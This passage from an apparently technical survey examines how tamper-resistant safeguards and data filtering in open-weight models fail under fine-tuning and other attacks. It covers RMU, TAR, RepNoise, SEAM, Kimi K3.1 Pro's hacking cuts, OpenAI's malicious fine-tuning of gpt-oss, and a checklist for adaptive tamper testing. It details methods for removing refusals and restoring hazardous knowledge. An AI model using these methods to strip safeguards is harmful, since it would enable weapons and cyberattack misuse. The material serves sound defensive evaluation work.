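- For text with no confident label, training proceeds normally and can change both groups.

At the end, the developer sets θ_forget to zero, which deletes whatever it contains.

Most of the knowledge a model learns from unlabelled hazardous text goes into the forget weights, though some could still enter the retain weights. Once the forget weights hold some knowledge of a subject, the model uses them to process any text on that subject, so training on that text mainly updates those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

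They also measured how much knowledge escapes, using a model with 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

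With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. With the method tested here, leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that trend continues, the method would suit large models well, but a commercial model can be tens of thousands of times larger than the largest one in this experiment.

For the fine-tuning test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed. The weak filter here left out only articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science.

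| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To restore biology knowledge in the SGTM model, an attacker therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as an ordinary model was trained on, compared with less than a tenth for the RMU model. The attacker had to reteach the subject to the SGTM and filtered models, but in the RMU model the retraining mostly exposed knowledge that was still there.

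Each of Shilov and colleagues' steps used about 260,000 biology tokens, compared with about 30,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, so the 350 steps here are not a worse result than the 10,000 there. The gap is smaller in tokens, at 92 million against 305 million, but even this comparison is rough because the models and targets were so different.

SGTM's resistance may also come partly from making the model slightly weaker. SGTM slows general learning by about 5%, and a less capable model takes longer to learn anything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, SGTM's advantage disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning, where it matched the weak filter. Its main benefit is therefore its tolerance of labelling errors. The researchers expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt. Their models were too small for a meaningful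 WMDP test.

The method also seems to depend on starting early. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge out of a model after pretraining. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers deleted the experts meant to hold the hazardous knowledge. Masking had stopped new hazardous text from changing the original experts, but it had not removed the hazardous knowledge they already contained.

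The full method, REX, adds two mechanisms that push existing knowledge towards the removable experts. Deleting those experts still leaves 30.5 to 36.6 points of WMDP biology accuracy in the rest of the model, which a separate cleanup stage then removes. Because the cleanup works on a finished model, it would need the same fine-tuning tests as any other unlearning method.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to limit the hacking ability of a model close to the frontier by removing some of its training data. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The company announced the model in October 2026 and published its weights in November.

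In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased the additional training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the open-weight version but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The additional training therefore added 47.7 points with the cuts, compared with 57.2 without them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement.

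AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that surpass the most capable existing models at hacking. The released model scored 81%, below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's score. Moonshot's goal was limited, because a model that scores 81% can meet it and still be a very capable hacking tool.

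The published comparison covers only the model as released, and neither Maier's account nor the press coverage describes a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. Undoing the cuts completely would add only 9.5 points on Moonshot's own test, so most of the skill is available without tampering.

The first outside results after the weights came out agree with this. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests on three simulated company networks. It found Kimi about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June without publishing its weights. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Neither model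 completed the attack on the hardest network.

Kimi refused none of the tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that the Institute ran Kimi as released but had to disable safeguards on Mythos 5. Kimi's results are therefore for an untampered model, and they don't show how much more capable fine-tuning could make it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting attacks in joint British and American tests either. But K3 was much less capable than K3.1 Pro. On an older simulated network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

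### Facts, inclinations and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for a model's inclinations, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies that filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate with prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of those studies, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need rare information to be abusive or compliant, so a little fine-tuning can teach it to be either. But facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest of its training data.

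Hacking fits neither category well. It draws on some specialist facts, but a model also has to read unfamiliar code, predict what the code does with unexpected input, write a program and correct it when it fails. A model can learn all of these skills from ordinary programming. An engineer who tracks down a memory error to fix it has already done much of the work needed to exploit it. A developer can remove texts about attacks, but removing the underlying ability would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses.

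The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The model started from Kimi K3, which already had some hacking ability, and Moonshot's cuts affected only the later training. Moonshot may also have missed relevant data, and Maier notes that it published no details about the training data. Any of these could explain why so much skill survived, and comparing two finished models isn't enough to distinguish between them.

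Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that filtering can limit some skills. However, multiplication is easy to recognise in training data, and a model doesn't practise it while adding. Finding security flaws in software is hard to separate from finding ordinary bugs, so a filter can't cleanly remove one skill and keep the other.

The distinction also matters for biology. *Deep Ignorance* used multiple-choice questions to test factual knowledge in models whose developers chose not to train them to compete with others of their size. Making a weapon would also require planning experiments and working out why they fail, and a model may learn much of that from harmless science. A stronger model could therefore do more with the same incomplete knowledge, or with a few documents in its prompt.

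An experiment like Shilov and colleagues' could measure how differently filtering affects facts and skills. A developer would train two coding models from scratch, one without any security material, and then count how many tokens of that material the filtered model needs to match the other's hacking ability. If it needs almost as many as the other model was originally trained on, filtering works for hacking too. If it needs only a small fraction of that, most of the skill had already come from general coding ability.

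## Why the tests misled, and what a broad test includes

Each safeguard in the table did well in at least one demanding test and badly in another. The last column gives the main difference between the two tests.

| Safeguard | Test passed | Test failed | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Prompt attacks | Fine-tuning, even on harmless text | The attack changed the weights |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning, and a stronger attack on the embeddings | The attack changed the weights or embeddings |
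| RepNoise | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | The same fine-tuning with shuffled data | Order of the data |
| TAR | Most of its developers' fine-tuning attacks | LoRA, lower learning rates, a gentler start | Settings and method of training |
| Booster | Fine-tuning on a customer's partly harmful data | Full-strength fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Strength and method of training |
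| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning on a customer's partly harmful data | Full-strength fine-tuning | Strength of training |
| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning at five learning rates | An edit that suppresses refusal | Type of tampering |
| ReFAT | Suppression of the refusal direction | Harmful fine-tuning | Type of tampering |
| TokenBuncher | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Combination of methods |
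| Data filtering | About 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing topics | Questions with the answer in the prompt | Where the knowledge came from |

Only some of these failures contradict the developers' claims. RepNoise and TAR failed against fine-tuning, which their developers had set out to stop. The developers of circuit breakers and ReFAT had not tested them against fine-tuning, and Booster's developers meant it for a company that controls the training itself.

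In several cases the developers had already found the weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed that LoRA succeeded against TAR, the RepNoise and SEAM papers report failures in their appendices, and O'Brien and colleagues published the results of putting the answer in the prompt. Anyone who relied on the headline figures would have missed most of these results.

### Four causes

TAR is the clearest example of a safeguard that makes training unstable, and SpecDef does so on purpose. SEAM is only a partial example, because the model collapsed at the two highest learning rates but kept refusing at the lower ones. RepNoise is a poor example, because its dependence on the order of the data might be a sign of instability, but a defence tuned to one particular order would show the same dependence. Where a safeguard resists tampering because it makes training unstable, smaller or smoother training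 steps should remove it.

RMU and most of the other unlearning methods from 2024 hid knowledge without removing it, so training on harmless data, rounding the weights and making simple edits brought it back. TAR also hid knowledge, since training a TAR-protected model on biology texts restored some of its knowledge of computer security. RepNoise again fits this explanation poorly, because general language ability might account for the harmful answers that returned. Safeguards based on refusal, such as SEAM, leave the knowledge in place by design.

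A third cause applies to nearly every case: the developer fitted the safeguard to a sample of attacks. Zloczower and colleagues found a limited picture of the attacker in all fifteen defences they surveyed. This applies to defences like Vaccine and Booster, which set a fixed limit on the attack. It also applies to RepNoise, which scrambles activations only in the current weights, and to SEAM, because nothing enforces its link between harmful and harmless training after release. Zloczower and colleagues did not include RepNoise or SEAM in their experiments.

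This cause explains many failures, but few could be predicted from it, because every developer trains against a finite sample of attacks. The outcome depends on how far the protection extends beyond that sample. ReFAT's training also made jailbreaks less effective, while Booster failed against longer attacks of the kind it had simulated. The defence VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B through a whole attack, although the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

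Filtering removed knowledge that someone could supply again. The fine-tuning test was a reasonably accurate measure of what the weights contained, and would mislead only a reader who assumed that a model can't help with a subject it never learned. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, so a filtered model might also be worse at finding and using documents. They know of no direct test of this in large models. None of the four causes applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because most of its hacking skill was available without any tampering.

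The causes overlap. TAR fits the descriptions of unstable training, hidden knowledge and a narrow sample of attacks, so fixing the unstable training would still leave hazardous biology knowledge in the model's weights.

### The precedent in image recognition

Defences that obstruct gradients have a longer history in image recognition. There the attacker changes a picture instead of the model, often too slightly to see, so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by computing the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels and following it.

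In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers used new attacks to defeat six of those seven completely and the other partly, staying within the threat model set out in each defence's paper.

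One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and so does 0.65. A small change in brightness therefore usually has no effect on the encoding, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The defence's developers reported 50% accuracy under attack. When Athalye and colleagues took their gradients from a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 0%.

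The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, and reported 80%. The better attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The combined model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. The strongest attack its developers tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture, and accuracy fell to zero.

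TAR failed in much the same way as thermometer encoding. Both defenses stopped ordinary gradient descent but left the underlying weakness in place. Attacks got past TAR with a gentler start and past thermometer encoding with a smooth approximation.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has got stuck. One sign is that a one-step attack does better than a longer one. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on how far it can change the picture. An attacker who can redraw the whole picture should always win, so this failure suggests that the attack is flawed. The same applies to tampering, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. If a very long run with plenty of suitable data fails, testers should suspect a problem with the run before they credit the safeguard.

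Developers of image defences responded by testing more carefully. Hardly any had used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen recent defences they chose. Only some of these defences obstructed gradients. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote both of these papers, later worked with Qi and colleagues on the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR.

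Some image defences held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two that didn't obstruct gradients, which both used adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks. But the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not carry over to other threat models. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes that people can't see.

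This record gives some hope for methods like TAR, which also train against simulated attacks. But the defender of an image model knows how large a change to prepare for, because an adversarial example must stay close to the original picture. People who fine-tune a model can move its weights as far as their budget allows.

### What a single run can show

Even a well-designed attack can fail through bad luck. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in any one run, depending on the random seed. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

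P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, four out of five single-run tests would make the safeguard look secure. But an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success in one run | After 5 runs | After 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The attacker can test the model with some questions after each run and discard the runs that failed. If each run succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. A safeguard that defeats 80% of runs therefore multiplies the attacker's costs by five, from $20 to about $100 if each run costs $20.

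A few failed attacks also prove little. If five runs out of five fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.45, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.05 takes 59 failures in a row. Qi and colleagues' five runs per attack were enough to refute the claims for RepNoise and TAR because some runs succeeded, but five failures would not have confirmed those claims.

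The same arithmetic can mislead a developer who compares many versions of a safeguard. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time against every version, so all of them are equally weak. If the developer tests 20 versions once each, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) that at least one will survive. If the developer publishes that version's score, the version will look robust when it was only lucky. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again with new seeds. The search for RepNoise's settings carried this risk, although the formula doesn't apply exactly because similar versions attacked with the same data are not independent.

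### The gap between developers and outside testers

Casper and colleagues describe a gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Developers claim their safeguards withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance only up to several hundred training steps. Single runs and narrow searches help explain this gap.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so both figures could describe the same attack. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look at least several times larger than the original wording supports. The comparison is clearer for TAR because its developers reduced their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

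The outside figure is approximate. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put current resistance at a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best, and said curating the training data improves it about tenfold. Casper also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, so the tenfold figure should not yet count as outside confirmation.

### The contents of a broad test

Each item in this list responds to a failure that a narrower test missed or obscured.

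1. **Several random seeds.** Shuffling the data was enough to defeat RepNoise, and repeated runs defeated TAR in attacks that it had seemed to survive.
2. **Standard training software.** The original code for attacking RepNoise was weaker than a common library, and nothing in its published scores revealed this.
3. **A search over settings.** TAR failed at a lower learning rate and with a gentler start. Testers should search on the defended model, because the best settings for the original model may not suit it.
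4. **Long runs with regular measurements.** Booster's protection weakened as the amount of data grew. Running the same attack on the undefended model shows how much of the resistance comes from the safeguard.
5. **Different methods of training.** LoRA defeated TAR, and reinforcement learning defeated Booster. Tamirisa and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and called for tests of other kinds of tampering.
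6. **Harmless as well as harmful data.** Harmless text restored knowledge that RMU had hidden. Mixtures belong in the test too, since some unlearned models withstood ordinary data but not a mixture of ordinary and forgotten material.
7. **Training-free edits.** SEAM resisted fine-tuning but not the suppression of refusal, and rounding the weights can undo unlearning.
8. **Adaptive attacks.** Testers need to work out how the safeguard operates and design an attack on that mechanism. Qi and colleagues arrived at the gentler start by plotting TAR's loss and gradients.
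9. **Several question formats.** The first public TAR model knew much more biology in its ordinary chat format than the standard test had suggested.
10. **Missing information in the prompt.** Filtered models can use a document that supplies what their training left out.
11. **Utility checks before and after the attack.** MMLU scores concealed how badly TAR had damaged the model's arithmetic, so at least one check should require written answers.
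12. **Worst-case reporting.** TAR's average hid the success of LoRA. A report should give the worst result beside the average, with the number of runs.

An automatic search can't replace an adaptive attack. It can try many learning rates, but it won't reveal that refusal depends on one direction in the activations unless someone has already programmed an attack on that direction. TamperBench covers much of the list, but not reinforcement learning or edits that suppress refusal.

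### TamperTest's curve

Many tests measure a model before an attack and again at the end, which says nothing about how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead measure safety and utility every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They combine the results into a tamper resistance integral, or TRI. Divided by the length of the attack, it is:

TRI = (1/T) · ∫ S(t) · U(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

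S(t) is safety after t steps, measured as the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. U(t) is the model's average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks, and T is the total number of steps. The paper's formula omits the division by T, but its published scores are all below 1 and make sense only with that division.

Suppose two models keep a utility of 0.6 throughout the attack. Their safety starts at 0.75, the level expected from guessing, and drops to 0.3 when the safeguard fails, at step 400 for the first model and step 50 for the second. In a test at the end of the attack, both score S · U = 0.18. The TRI is about 0.40 for the first and 0.21 for the second because it is higher when the safeguard lasts longer.

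Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by utility at each step before averaging. Otherwise, a model that was safe but useless early in the attack and capable but unsafe later would get credit for both safety and utility, even though it never had both at once.

Eleven models underwent full fine-tuning on four kinds of data. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without a special tampering defence, came first with a score of 0.358. A Llama model trained against simulated changes to its activations scored 0.321, and the one with circuit breakers scored 0.297. The TAR model came last with 0.145 in the results table, although the text gives 0.161.

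The smaller differences between models mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that the Llama model that scored 0.321 did better than the undefended baseline, which scored 0.316. But halving the batch size changed the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times that difference. Also, the baseline was Llama 3.1, while the defended models were versions of Llama 3.

TAR's average safety score was 0.917, above the 0.75 that guessing would earn. Its average utility score was 0.144, below the 0.25 that guessing would earn on four-option questions. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which would raise its safety score and lower its utility score.

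The TRI also depends heavily on the length of the attack. If the attack in the example ran for 5,000 steps, the two models would score about 0.20 and 0.18, and the first model's advantage would almost disappear. The integral also lowers a model's score when the model loses utility under attack, even though SEAM is meant to cause that loss. A single TRI therefore can't distinguish a model that was poor at release from one that became useless under attack.

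The curves are more informative than the integral. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and ability separately. An attacker can stop at any point on such a curve and keep that checkpoint, so a report should also state the lowest safety score the model reached while it was still useful.

### Claims with stated limits

A test with all twelve items would still leave most possible attacks untried. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, while its developer would have to show that no attack can work. A mathematical proof could go further than tests. Tse and colleagues mention early research on provable security limits for AI models, but say that nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of frontier models.

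A developer can still make a useful claim by stating what it covers, as manufacturers of safes do. The TL-15 rating limits the time, the tools and the point of attack, which ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) restricts to the door and front face. A burglar who cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe therefore hasn't shown that the rating was false. UL (2009) lists a separate class, TL-15X6, for safes that also resist attacks on the body, and other classes for torches and explosives. The testers study a safe's drawings and specifications before they try to open it, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, so the test is adaptive.

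A similar claim for a language model would include the types of tampering, the attacker's budget, the number of runs, the worst score and the loss of ordinary ability. For TAR, it might cover about 500 steps of full fine-tuning with the optimiser, schedule and learning rates used in its training. It would exclude LoRA and a gentler start to fine-tuning, and it would include the model's loss of school-level arithmetic. Few developers would release a dangerous model based on such a claim, but they would know what protection they had.

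Broad tests require many training runs. TamperBench gives eight of its nine attacks 40 trials each, so one model requires 320 runs, and repeating each with five seeds would take 1,600. Testers can avoid most of these runs by searching with one seed and repeating only the most damaging settings. Repeating five settings with five new seeds each adds 25 runs. Testers can also stop as soon as one attack within the claimed limits succeeds, so only a safeguard that keeps withstanding attacks needs the full set of runs. It's harder to decide which attacks to leave out, since Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which ones are redundant.

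Partial resistance can also be worth having against accidents and unskilled attackers, as Qi and colleagues accept, if the developer describes it accurately. How much it helps against a determined attacker depends on what the attacker would need to overcome it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Extra training steps are a similarly small obstacle, but a need for rare data or expert knowledge could be a greater one. A developer who claims that a safeguard makes attacks harder should therefore state separately how much computation, money, data and expertise an attack requires, so that readers can judge which of these an attacker would lack.

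Delaying an attacker protects a model less than it protects a safe, because a burglar has to finish before the police arrive, while someone with a downloaded model can work undisturbed and start again from a fresh copy after every failure.

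## How developers and regulators use tampering tests before release

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer can assume that someone will remove its safeguards, remove them itself, and measure what the model can then do. If the model can't give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack even without its safeguards, their strength matters much less.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

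OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

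OpenAI's researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

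The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
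|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers leave out | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

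Refusal tests reveal little about a model's ability, as the Gryphon test shows. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

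Training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on them. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools.

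An attacker could also make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that when searching open-source code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that guided the release decision, which were whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High capability. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

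### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of several outside reviewers of the method (METR, 2025). It saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight in its table.

OpenAI strengthened the attack after METR's review. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so METR considered the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important for deciding whether a model counts as High. It recommended training on material closer to that test, and OpenAI added the exercises with faulty laboratory procedures. METR also asked for extra checks on the test. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

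METR's role was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one change, the removal of a reference to the confidential draft, which METR says did not affect its conclusions.

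METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published what a model must score to count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. The thresholds matter because the fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to o3 on several tests, and METR describes o3 as close to High. Without them, outsiders can't tell how large an error would have changed the decision.

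### How a weak attack understates the risk

Like a test of a safeguard, this method is only as good as the attacks it uses. Let H(a(θ)) be the model's score on a test of harmful ability after attack a. The worst case is then:

C(θ) = max H(a(θ)), over all attacks a in A with cost(a) ≤ B

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so their highest score is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could reach. Suppose a developer won't release a model that scores above 60 after tampering. Its best attack reaches 55, so it releases the weights, and a more skilled attacker then reaches 65. A developer that hopes to release a model also has little incentive to keep looking for a better attack.

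OpenAI made a serious attempt, using the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models. It also checked whether other methods would raise the scores. Having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. In cybersecurity, no alternative method added more than four percentage points. These results suggest that the researchers had got most of what their approach could achieve, but they provide little evidence about approaches nobody tried.

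Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools were simple. They also did no further pretraining, for instance on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. This omission matters because supplying the missing knowledge is the obvious way to attack a filtered model. They have some evidence that further pretraining wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but its o4-mini model, which had no such cut and similar general ability, did no better on the biology tests. However, this comparison doesn't show what training on the most hazardous documents would do.

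Methods for drawing out a model's capabilities also keep improving after its release. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can fine-tune the same weights with the techniques and tools of 2026, so a developer needs to leave a safety margin for attacks that don't exist yet.

Outsiders often can't judge how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's abilities during testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that detailed lists of the conditions used to do this were among the less developed parts of all three. A low score in such a report could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

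### Inkling and Code World Model

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes three kinds of test that it ran on Inkling and a smaller version.

The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find out the worst the model could do.

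Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered more than test scores, because a model no more capable than those could still be easier to customise or use for harm.

The conclusion is plausible, because Inkling wasn't the strongest open model. On one difficult programming test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it scores 54.3%, compared with 62.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But the card gives no scores for the versions whose refusals the company had suppressed, so readers can't check from it how much harmful ability the attack brought out. Its StrongREJECT result of 98.6% measures only how well the released model declines harmful requests. The card also recommends adding filters to catch jailbreaks, but an attacker can leave them off.

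Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open models. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning for the comparison. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

Meta left fine-tuning out of its tests on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is hard to defend, because a malicious user can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. The omission may also have distorted the comparison. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without attempting it, possibly because of safety training. Some scores may therefore reflect safety training rather than ability.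 Meta acknowledges that a fuller test would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it.

### Comparing a new model with existing ones

The argument from added risk is sound but limited. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding another does little to stop an attacker. OpenAI's comparison was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not its rivals, and so probably overestimated its lead.

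However, a comparison of this kind can't show that the total risk is acceptable, and its baseline shifts with every release. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of harmful ability, and developers consider an increase of 2 points negligible. If five successive releases each raise the best score by 2 points, it reaches 60. If a score of 58 is enough to help a novice build a weapon, the fourth release reaches that level even though its increase was considered negligible. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

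The baseline has risen quickly. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other open models, and gpt-oss then became one of the three models against which Meta judged Code World Model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the AI testing centre at NIST, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. A developer could therefore release a much more capable model under a finding of "no added risk" in mid-2026 than in August 2025.

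An absolute limit avoids this problem, but it requires knowing how much ability is too much and can lead a developer to withhold a model when people can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI used both kinds of limit but kept the absolute one private. Moonshot aimed to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from surpassing the best existing models at hacking, which is a purely relative limit.

### European and American rules

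The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can meet these obligations by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

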